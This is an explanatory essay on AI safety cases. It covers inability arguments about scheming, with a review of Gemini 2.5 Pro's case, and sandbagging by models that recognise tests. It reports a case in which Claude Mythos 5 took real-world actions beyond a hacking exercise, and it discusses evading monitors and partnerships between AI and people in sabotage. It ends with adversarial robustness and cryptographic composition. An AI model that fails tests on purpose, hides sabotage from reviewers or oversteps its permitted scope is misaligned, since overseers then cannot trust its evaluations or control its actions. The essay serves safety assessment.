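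Krueger was talking mainly about superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people at everything, and the reply is weak for such systems. No tester could stand in for one or be confident of finding its best attack. Testing the system itself would avoid the need for a stand-in, but the system might recognise the test and fail on purpose.

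## When the adversary is the AI system itself

A developer that treats its own AI system as the adversary has a single, known adversary, so it has to rule out classes of adversary and also show that the system belongs to one of them. By contrast, a planner who rules out burglars with crowbars doesn't need to know which class any particular burglar belongs to, because the claim about crowbars is still true if one turns up with a grinder.

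Let m be the AI system and C a class of systems. The argument needs two premises.

1. Exclusion: P(a) ≤ p for every a in C.
2. Membership: m belongs to C.

Therefore, P(m) ≤ p. In an inability argument, C is the class of systems that lack some capability K. The exclusion claim is then that causing the harm requires K, and the membership claim is that m lacks K. The two claims need different evidence. Tests of the model can help show that it lacks K, but whether the harm requires K depends on where the model is deployed, what it can access and who monitors it.

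### From a threat scenario to a score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument step by step in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. Their example is about misuse (whether a model would help people carry out cyberattacks), but a developer can follow the same steps when the model itself is the adversary.

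In an inability argument, a system counts as unable to do X only if it could not do X even without safeguards. If safeguards stop it, the developer is making a control argument. If it could do X but would consistently choose not to, the developer is making an argument from trustworthiness.

The developer begins with threat scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. This inference is riskier for AI models than for human attackers, because a model can fail at tasks people find easy and still succeed at ones they find hard.

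The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which it can set safely and on which performance correlates with performance on the real task. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. As with Anthropic's rule-out tests, a proxy task is adequate only if the model's failure at it implies that the scenario is not a concern.

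Next, the developer sets a threshold based on how well different kinds of people do on the tasks with only internet search, which it can estimate by running experiments or asking experts. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could tempt a developer to pick tasks its model is bad at, and suggest that outsiders check which tasks it picks.

The developer also needs evidence of good elicitation. At the most demanding standard, testers give the model tools such as a web browser, write software that lets it work through long tasks, and train it further on examples of success. They keep revising these aids until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. They also document the process and let independent reviewers read transcripts of individual runs. Goemans and colleagues allow less effort when the attacker is unsophisticated, since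 such an attacker wouldn't elicit the model's full capabilities either. That allowance doesn't apply when the model is the adversary, because a model working for its own ends might use all of its capabilities.

### Scores close to the threshold

Suppose apprentices solve 35 of 100 exercises on average, so the developer sets the threshold at 35. Non-experts solve 18 using model X and 30 using model Y. Both models pass, but Y's result is much weaker evidence. If the exercises are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 10 to 26 for X and about 21 to 39 for Y, which includes the threshold. If a better prompt raised both scores by half, X's would rise to 27 and Y's to 45, which is above the threshold. If the developer had overestimated apprentices and they solved only 28, X would still pass but Y would not.

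AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says more generally that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because it then matters more whether the tests are realistic, the threshold is in the right place and the model is sandbagging. AISI considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It expects developers of more capable systems to need further arguments, such as that safeguards prevent misuse. Those arguments will usually still rely on some inability claim, for example that the model can't deliberately cause the harm itself.

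### The argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) sets out the case's logic and tests each part.

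1. To cause severe harm by scheming, the model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Therefore, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and "top human-level" means on par with the most skilled people. Situational awareness consists of knowing facts about language models and the setting the AI system works in, using those facts to get things done, and looking for new ones.

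The conclusion follows from the premises, since the harm supposedly needs both capabilities and the model only has to lack one. The second finding adds less safety than it seems to, because the developer used the same method for both findings, inferring a lack of the capability from poor results on proxy tasks. If the developer has a 10% chance of being wrong about stealth and an independent 10% chance of being wrong about awareness, the chance of being wrong about both is 1%. But if half of each 10% comes from a shared cause, such as a model that deliberately fails both sets of tests, that chance is at least 5%.

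Phuong and colleagues base the requirement for top human-level stealth on a comparison with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as good at concealment as those people to succeed.

### An undefined harm and an unclear system

Phuong and colleagues do not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The main claim in the published diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the argument covers only harm by scheming.

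The reviewers could not tell exactly which system the case covered or where it would operate. The tests mainly examined the language model alone, but a deployed model also has instructions, tools, a memory and people who review its output. "Internal deployment" might mean the AI laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. Joint validity requires every part of the argument to concern the same system and the same harm, but the conclusion here is about a system that differs from the one tested and that nobody has fully described.

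### Whether severe harm needs top human-level stealth

The reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without being especially good at concealment. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both companies had controls, but these failed without anyone having to hide anything.

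Only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, since Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion. Both incidents were also accidents, while Phuong and colleagues were writing about deliberate harm. A saboteur has to get a harmful change past a reviewer on purpose, which takes some stealth. But the CrowdStrike update shows that a very damaging change can pass while looking like routine work, so a saboteur might need only enough stealth to make a bad change look like an honest mistake. The example therefore leaves open whether harm needs some stealth, but it is good evidence against requiring the highest human level of stealth.

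The reviewers add that the workplace could supply part of what the model lacks. A model with little awareness of its situation may find the relevant facts in its instructions or in its memory of earlier sessions. It may need little skill at concealment if it works faster than people can check, or if each step looks harmless. A model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. Phuong and colleagues had listed some of these doubts, including the speed of AI systems and the chance that developers would oversee them less closely than they oversee employees, but had not resolved them.

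The sources cited for the awareness requirement also give it weak support, although the diagram labels them as expert consensus. The reviewers found that they establish only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. None establishes how much awareness severe harm requires, and one discusses AI failures that require no such awareness.

### Whether the model lacks the capabilities

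The reviewers then asked how strongly the test results supported the claim that the model lacked stealth and awareness. Results support a claim to the extent that they are more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A model without situational awareness would fail the awareness tests, but so would an aware model that was bad at using tools. The reviewers sorted the evidence into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They did not publish numerical estimates because they thought these would be too subjective.

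| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the capability | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the capability where it will be used | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The bottom row matters most for the safety argument, and it is weak in both columns. A conclusion that depends on several claims can be less well supported than any one of them, so two moderately supported claims about stealth can lead to a weakly supported conclusion.

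There is also less evidence than the number of tests implies. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over weeks of work. The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other, it has to get past an automatic monitor. They judged two others to be weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

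The reviewers also doubt that behavioural tests alone could be enough. In their experience, developers of systems that can cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method can do that by testing a system only from the outside. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that probability would take about three billion consecutive failed attempts. The objection is weaker if the standard is looser. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of a tolerated probability, which is a million times higher, but tests on a few dozen tasks can't demonstrate that either.

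Finally, Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that the model might have been sandbagging, but offered no argument that it wasn't. The reviewers consider this circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model lacks the capability that they are supposed to show it lacks. A model that could think strategically about its own situation, even to a limited degree, would be able to fail the awareness tests on purpose and would have a reason to.

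### How far the review goes

The reviewers praised Phuong and colleagues for making a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving a model has the right aims, designing thoughtful tests, and releasing those tests publicly. They found the case more open about its structure and weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a model, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular.

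Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case, and some had never worked on safety cases before. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and saw no unpublished material. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own conclusion. They held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. Some of what they found missing would ordinarily be left out of a research paper.

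The review shows that the published argument does not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, though the review gives no evidence that the model was capable of it. The model may well have belonged to the harmless class, but the argument alone gave decision-makers weaker grounds for thinking so than its wording suggests.

### An inability that depends on oversight

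In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and four other researchers returned to the case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company called RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write the robots' software, and its safety team tries to reuse Google DeepMind's argument as part of its own.

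The team finds that it can't. The argument rules out only severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wants to keep losses below $10 million. The original claim also concerns use inside Google, where Phuong and colleagues could make assumptions about the quality of oversight. RobotCorp buys the model without Google's code reviewers and monitors.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that the supposed inability case was really a control case. The exclusion premise was that a model without top human-level stealth cannot cause severe harm, and this holds only if overseers catch every model with less stealth than that. Without the overseers, a clumsy model could do as much damage as a stealthy one. Goemans and colleagues' definition requires an inability claim to hold without any safeguards, so this claim doesn't qualify.

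The label affects what else the developer has to prove. If the argument relies on oversight, the developer needs evidence that reviewers notice harmful changes, can act in time, and will not become careless as they come to trust the model. Phuong and colleagues provided none of this, because an inability argument would not have needed it.

RobotCorp's team eventually relies mainly on new controls and plans to drop the inherited inability argument. The team also changes the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. The exercise doesn't show that a control argument would succeed, since the company is fictional and nobody has collected evidence about the controls. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless expect inability arguments will probably not remain viable for the most capable systems. They cite a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents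 and the AI company Hugging Face, in which they say the agents displayed stealth and situational awareness.

Developers can test safeguards with control evaluations, in which testers play an uncooperative model with a specified level of ability and see whether the safeguards hold. The developers must still show that the real model is no more capable than the one the testers played.

### Tests that the model can recognise

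A model's score depends on both its ability and its effort. A high score identifies the model's capability class unless the model cheated, but a low score could come from either a weak model or a strong one that is failing on purpose.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous capability. A model without the capability always fails the test, and a model that has it and tries its best fails one time in ten. If the model fails, the probability that it has the capability drops from 20% to about 2.4%. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that a capable model would recognise every test of this kind and fail on purpose. The same failure then lowers the probability only to about 12%. More tests would eventually expose a capable model that was trying, but not one that was failing on purpose, so repeated failures can never lower the probability below about 11%.

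To sandbag without instructions, a model has to recognise the test, have a reason to fail, and fail convincingly. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 findings were that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. Recognising tests has since become common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

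A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure that it is, and a model that recognises a test may still do its best. Alignment evaluations also measure how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do. But when models often recognise tests, evaluators lose one of the simpler reasons to trust a low score, which is that the model didn't know it was being tested.

A dispute over another of Anthropic's models shows how hard it is to interpret results once models can recognise tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used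 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. Both explanations fit the test results, but only better training would give reason to expect the newer models to behave well when they think nobody is testing them.

Developers can reduce the doubt by training the model further on examples of success at the task, as Goemans and colleagues recommend. They argue that a scheming model could not keep hiding its ability through this training unless its capabilities had jumped suddenly and significantly. They add that developers can watch for such jumps by tracking how each generation of models improves. But the method can fail if the examples are poor or if the model learns the examples but not the general skill.

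Evaluators can also read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The review also detected many cases of cheating, so the reasoning revealed at least some misconduct. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. This evidence is only as reliable as the written reasoning and the developer's answers, and AISI found in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

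### When low risk rests on limited capability

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses an inability claim as part of a longer argument about misalignment. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely to pervade their behaviour, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. If these claims were independent and well supported, a mistake about the models' capabilities would not defeat the argument. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognise tests more often than it believes.

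METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October 2026. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models the right aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

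Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an expert reading of the developer's own evidence rather than a separate test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic has since raised its rating to low, and METR's agreement depends mainly on a limit that each new model may exceed.

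That limit is also becoming harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish a limit without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading AI research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task, and both its test results and some additional information from Anthropic were consistent with earlier trends. This is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but the model did not fail a test that any dangerous model would pass.

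METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic provided extensive non-public data, covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI research itself. By November, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Automating research is a different capability from acting covertly, so this finding doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. But if that claim fails for a later model, the argument that misalignment risk is low will depend on the safeguards and the alignment training, which contributed much less to METR's agreement.

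## Checking whether separate results combine

A developer can soundly rule out thieves, misusers and its own AI system as threats, one at a time, and still have an unsafe system if the argument's third premise, joint validity, fails.

### One defence for every class

Suppose the shop owner worries about burglars and about dishonest staff. If every employee has a key and someone is always on the premises, burglars stay away. If the owner keeps the only key and sends everyone home at six, the staff can't steal at night. So there is a defence against burglars and a defence against staff, but the owner can't adopt both. Two statements are easy to confuse here:

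- For every class, there is a defence that stops it.
- There is a defence that stops every class.

If a single defence stops every class of adversary, then for each class there is a defence that stops it. The converse does not hold, because the two statements differ in the order of their quantifiers. A safety argument has to show that a single defence stops every class, since the owner must choose a defence before knowing which adversary will attack.

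Running two defences side by side may not help. For example, a door might use two classifiers to recognise employees on camera, where classifier A resists one kind of tampering with the picture and classifier B resists another. If the door opens when either classifier recognises an employee, an attacker can use either kind of tampering to fool the classifier that is weak against it and get in. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, warn that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of attack, may be robust to neither.

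If the door opens only when both classifiers agree, neither attacker can get in alone. But either can now lock out a real employee, and someone who can tamper in both ways at once may still get in. The designer therefore has to choose a rule for combining the defences that suits the harm they want to prevent.

Some recent image classifiers are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each picture to one of several specialists. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, point out that an attacker may be able to alter a picture so that the router picks a specialist that is weak against that attack. They therefore exclude extreme specialists. They score each candidate by its worst result across three kinds of attack and keep only those within two percentage points of the highest score.

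### Defences that compete

Sometimes the defences cannot be combined, because resisting one attack makes the system weaker against another. Research on image classifiers has measured this effect. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, but each only by a small amount. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change, so it can change a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 attack is an intermediate case that limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

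Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on some tasks, a model that resists ℓ∞ attacks cannot also resist ℓ1 attacks. In their artificial task, a program guesses whether a hidden label is +1 or −1. Its inputs are one strong clue, which usually equals the label, and many weak clues, which are mostly noise but lean slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak clues, each with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, their sum has an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

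An ℓ∞ attacker who can shift every clue by 0.04 can move the average sum from 200 to −200 but hardly affects the strong clue. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1 but move the sum by only 2. A program that relies on the strong clue resists the ℓ∞ attacker and fails against the ℓ1 attacker, while a program that relies on the sum does the opposite.

A cleverer program wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the strong clue indicates +1 and the weak clues lean towards −1. Either the label is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker has shifted the weak clues, or it is −1 and the ℓ1 attacker has flipped the strong one. The data look the same in both cases, so any answer is wrong in one of them. Averaged over the two attackers, every program has an error rate of at least 50%, so none does better than a program that always answers +1.

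The conflict between defences is less extreme on real photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained one classifier against ℓ∞ attacks and another against ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The first labelled 71.0% of pictures correctly under ℓ∞ attack, and the second labelled 66.2% correctly under ℓ1 attack. If the two defences did not conflict, a single classifier could in principle reach 66.2% against an attacker who chooses the kind of attack for each picture, but the best one reached 61.1%.

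*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) added ℓ2 attacks and used different limits, so its figures are not directly comparable. Its best method generated attacked pictures for training by trying all three kinds of attack at every step.

| Classifier trained against | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ2 attack | Under ℓ1 attack | When the attacker chooses |
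|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Neither of the classifiers in the first two rows gets above 27.5% against an attacker who can choose the type of attack. A careless developer could still quote 50.7% against ℓ∞ attacks from the first row, and 61.6% and 46.6% against the other two types from the second.

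*S2O* (2026) notes that when an attacker can choose among several attacks, a system's accuracy is at most its lowest accuracy against any one of them. It can be much lower, since different attacks may succeed on different pictures. If three attacks each succeed on 10% of pictures, an attacker who knows which one to use on each picture succeeds on between 10% and 30%. The sum of the separate success rates is therefore a safe upper limit, as long as all the rates were measured on the same system and the attacker uses one attack at a time.

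An attacker who mixes methods can exceed that limit. Tramèr and Boneh tested attackers who could rotate and shift a picture as well as change its pixels. On CIFAR10, the best classifier for this pair of attacks scored 65.7% when attackers had to choose one method for each picture and 56.0% when they could mix the two. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. The mixed attacks had no larger budget, since an attacker who used 30% of the rotation allowance had only 70% of the pixel allowance.

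Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes mattered less, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this kind of mixing doesn't help the attacker against a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, because the mixture's effect is a weighted average of the two separate effects and can't exceed the larger one. Whether mixing helps depends on the attacks and the system, so a designer has to test it.

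Later researchers have reduced the conflict without removing it. Training time was an early obstacle. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) reported that training against all three kinds of perturbation took six to ten times as long as training against one. Their method added shaped random noise to ℓ∞ training. It improved accuracy against an attacker who could choose among the three kinds by about 15 to 20 percentage points, and training took roughly 10% longer.

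In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) considered 21 kinds of attack, including simulated fog, blur and image compression. They took a classifier that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks, trained it further against one kind at a time, and measured how its resistance to the others changed. Training against pixel-limited attacks such as ℓ∞ improved resistance to most of the fog-like attacks, but training against most fog-like attacks weakened resistance to the pixel-limited ones. Overall, the losses were slightly larger than the gains.

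Fixing one weakness after another can therefore leave a system no better overall. Switching between attacks throughout training worked better, raising a weighted average of accuracy on CIFAR10 from 33.5% to 51.8%. But an average can rise while accuracy against the most effective attack falls, and an attacker looks for that attack.

The mixture-of-experts method is even more recent. On a version of the photographs with 100 categories, Zhang and Wang's classifier labelled about 58% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only about 18% when the attacker could choose among the three kinds of attack. The second figure was 2.37 percentage points higher than that of the strongest method they compared it with.

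### Coalitions

When adversaries cooperate, separate results may fail to combine even if each is mathematically proven. In secure multiparty computation, a well-understood example, several parties compute a result, such as their average salary, without revealing their private inputs to each other. The designer lists the coalitions that might form and assumes members of a coalition share everything they see.

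Suppose only parties 1 and 2 out of four might collude. Everyone can then send their input privately to party 3, who works out the answer and announces it. If only parties 3 and 4 might collude, party 1 can do this instead. Each threat is easy to handle alone, but a designer who doesn't know which pair will collude can't safely give the inputs to any one party.

A cleverer protocol doesn't solve the problem either. *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 2000) shows that when colluders follow the rules and only pool what they learn, the parties can compute every function securely against unlimited computing power if and only if no two coalitions on the list together include everyone. Coalitions {1,2} and {3,4} together include everyone, so no general protocol can be this secure whichever of the two colludes.

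To see why, suppose Alice runs parties 1 and 2, and Bob runs parties 3 and 4. A protocol that tolerated both coalitions would let Alice and Bob compute any function while learning nothing except the answer. They can't do this even for AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

1. If Alice has 0, the answer is 0 whatever Bob has. She must learn nothing about his input, so each possible conversation must be equally likely whether he has 0 or 1.
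2. If Bob has 0, each conversation must be equally likely whether Alice has 0 or 1, for the same reason.
3. The probability of a conversation is one factor that depends on Alice's input multiplied by another that depends on Bob's. Given the first two steps, changing either input leaves its factor the same for every conversation that can occur when both have 0.
4. All four combinations of inputs therefore produce the same conversations equally often. If Alice has 1, she can't tell whether Bob has 0 or 1, so she can't work out the answer.

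The condition applies to the whole list of possible coalitions, so a designer can't check it one coalition at a time. Suppose there are four parties and party 1 might collude with any one of the others, which gives the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. Every party appears in at least one coalition, but any two coalitions together include only three parties because party 1 is in both. A protocol therefore exists for colluders who follow the rules. If the colluders might also break the rules, perfect security requires that no three coalitions together include everyone. These three coalitions do include everyone, so no perfectly secure protocol exists in that case.

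The impossibility doesn't apply to every function. For example, four parties can add their inputs securely whichever two collude, as long as all four follow the protocol. Designers can also tolerate larger coalitions of parties who follow the protocol if they rely on unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

An adversary may also have different powers over different parties. If it fully controls *a* parties and reads everything that *r* others know, perfect security for general functions requires more than 3*a* + 2*r* parties. Five parties are therefore enough against an adversary who controls one (3 < 5) or reads two (4 < 5), but not against one who controls one party and reads another, because 3 + 2 = 5. Ruling out control and reading separately would miss this combined case.

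In *MPC vs. SFE*, Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues study such mixtures in a single model and distinguish a calculation that happens once from one that continues and accepts new inputs. The distinction also matters outside cryptography, because evidence from a single use of a system may not cover an adversary who can return after seeing the first result.

### When the stronger class does not cover the weaker

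Ruling out the strongest adversary does not always rule out weaker ones, even when the classes are nested. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) describes how, under the standard definitions, a protocol can be secure against malicious parties, who may break its rules, but not against semi-honest ones, who only snoop.

Both definitions compare the protocol with an ideal version, in which a trusted referee collects the inputs and hands out the answer. The protocol is secure if an adversary can achieve nothing in it that they couldn't achieve in the ideal version. Suppose Alice has a bit x, Bob has a bit y, and only Bob should learn x AND y. In the protocol, Alice sends x to Bob.

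The protocol is secure against malicious adversaries but not against semi-honest ones. If Bob is semi-honest and y is 0, the referee would tell him only that the answer is 0, which reveals nothing about x, whereas the protocol reveals x. A malicious Bob could tell the referee that his bit is 1 and receive 1 AND x, which is x, so the protocol gives him nothing he couldn't get from the referee. A malicious Alice gains nothing either, because she receives no messages and can only choose which bit to send.

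A malicious Bob can do everything a semi-honest Bob can, so the classes of behaviour are nested. But security against each is judged relative to what that adversary could have learned anyway, so a protocol can be secure against a malicious Bob and insecure against a semi-honest one. Hazay and Lindell remove this anomaly by letting a semi-honest adversary change its input as well. This lowers the semi-honest standard, so a protocol that meets it can still reveal x to a Bob who honestly enters 0.

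The same mistake is possible with uplift. A state weapons programme with its own experts may gain nothing from a model that teaches basic laboratory methods, while a novice may gain a lot. The programme is the more capable adversary, but showing that it gets no uplift doesn't show that the novice gets none. The exclusion premise avoids this mistake because it limits each adversary's probability of success, not its uplift.

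### Chains of attacks

Separate results can also fail to combine when each class covers only one technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that each of the 44 attack vectors on their list is a single technique, and that a real campaign typically links several, in sequence or in parallel. Even if a company shows that no single technique gives access to its secrets, an attacker who uses two together might still reach them.

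Suppose an outsider has a 50% chance of tricking a junior employee out of a password, but that employee isn't allowed to see the company's secret code. Suppose also that the company's AI coding assistant can read all the code, that only staff can use it, and that a user who isn't authorised to see the secret code has a 20% chance of getting it from the assistant. Neither weakness alone lets the outsider get the code, but together they give the outsider a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance, if the two chances are independent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list leaks through internal AI tools as an emerging concern among security staff at leading AI companies.

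Testing every chain is impractical, since 44 techniques make 946 pairs and 13,244 groups of three. A designer can instead record what each technique requires and what it provides. The designer starts with what the adversary has, adds everything provided by techniques whose requirements are met, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the secret never appears, no chain of the listed techniques reaches it. This method ignores how likely each step is, so it may flag chains that would almost never work, and it can't find a chain that includes an unlisted technique.

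Chains can also run from one asset to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow a company to protect its model weights and its research know-how at different levels, but note that access to the weights can reveal some of the know-how. Anyone arguing that a class of attackers cannot steal the know-how therefore has to consider whether that class can steal the weights.

A similar gap can exist between categories of risk. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind's safety framework has separate thresholds for misuse, misalignment, and AI that contributes to AI research, but these do not cover misuse and misalignment combined. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered a person misusing a model that was scheming.

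Inability arguments are particularly vulnerable to such partnerships, because a partner may supply what the AI system lacks. The Gemini case relied partly on the model being unable to hide sabotage from the people who check its work. If one of those people wants the sabotage to succeed, they can approve it even when it is poorly hidden.

The partners can act at different times. The reviewers describe a path to harm in which a deployed model weakens the company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might weaken them deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it too much. Separate assessments could find that neither model can cause severe harm alone.

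### Combinations that hold

Separate defences can work together if someone designs the combination for that purpose. Engineers moving to new ciphers meant to resist quantum computers have to consider two attackers: one with a quantum computer that can break the old cipher, and one who has found a flaw in the new, less tested cipher. If the sender encrypted the message separately with each cipher and sent both copies, either attacker could read it.

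This kind of hybrid encryption sends a different random secret with each cipher and combines the secrets into one key for the message. The simplest way to combine them is XOR, which compares the secrets bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. If the secrets are 1011 and 0110, the key is 1101. An attacker who knows only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because all sixteen possible keys remain equally likely. The system therefore protects the message from an attacker who can break only one of the two ciphers, but two attackers who can each break a different one can share the secrets and compute the key.

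XOR is not secure against a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted except the target. Call the target (c1, c2), where c1 contains the secret K1 and c2 contains K2. The attacker needs only two queries to break it.

1. It encrypts a secret of its own, T, with the second cipher to get d2, and submits the pair (c1, d2).
2. The system returns K1 XOR T. The attacker knows T, so it can work out K1.
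3. It encrypts another secret of its own with the first cipher to get d1, submits (d1, c2), and works out K2 in the same way.
4. It combines K1 and K2 to get the key.

The rules allow both queries because neither pair is the target. The attack works even if both ciphers resist chosen-ciphertext attack on their own. The proof for the first cipher assumes that nobody will decrypt c1 for the attacker, but the combined system decrypts it whenever it is paired with a different second ciphertext. Designers can fix this by computing the key from a hash of both secrets and both ciphertexts, so that changing either ciphertext produces an unrelated key. With a suitable hash function, they can prove that the combined scheme resists chosen-ciphertext attack if at least one of the two ciphers does.

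A protocol proven secure on its own can also fail when other activity happens around it. For example, a chess novice can play two grandmasters by post, taking white against one and black against the other, and copy each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The novice would almost certainly lose either game alone, but by copying moves they will win one or draw both.

Universal composability, a framework that the cryptographer Ran Canetti introduced in 2001, defines security that holds even when a protocol runs alongside others. It compares the real protocol with a version run by a trusted referee, and adds an environment that represents everything outside the protocol. The environment chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. For every attacker on the real protocol, there must be a matching attacker on the referee's version such that no environment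 can tell the two versions apart with more than a tiny advantage over guessing.

A designer can then prove that a large system is secure when it uses referees, and afterward replace each referee with a real protocol. The guarantee holds even when many copies run at once, although the errors add up. If each replacement gives the environment an advantage of at most 2^−40, a thousand replacements give it at most about 2^−30.

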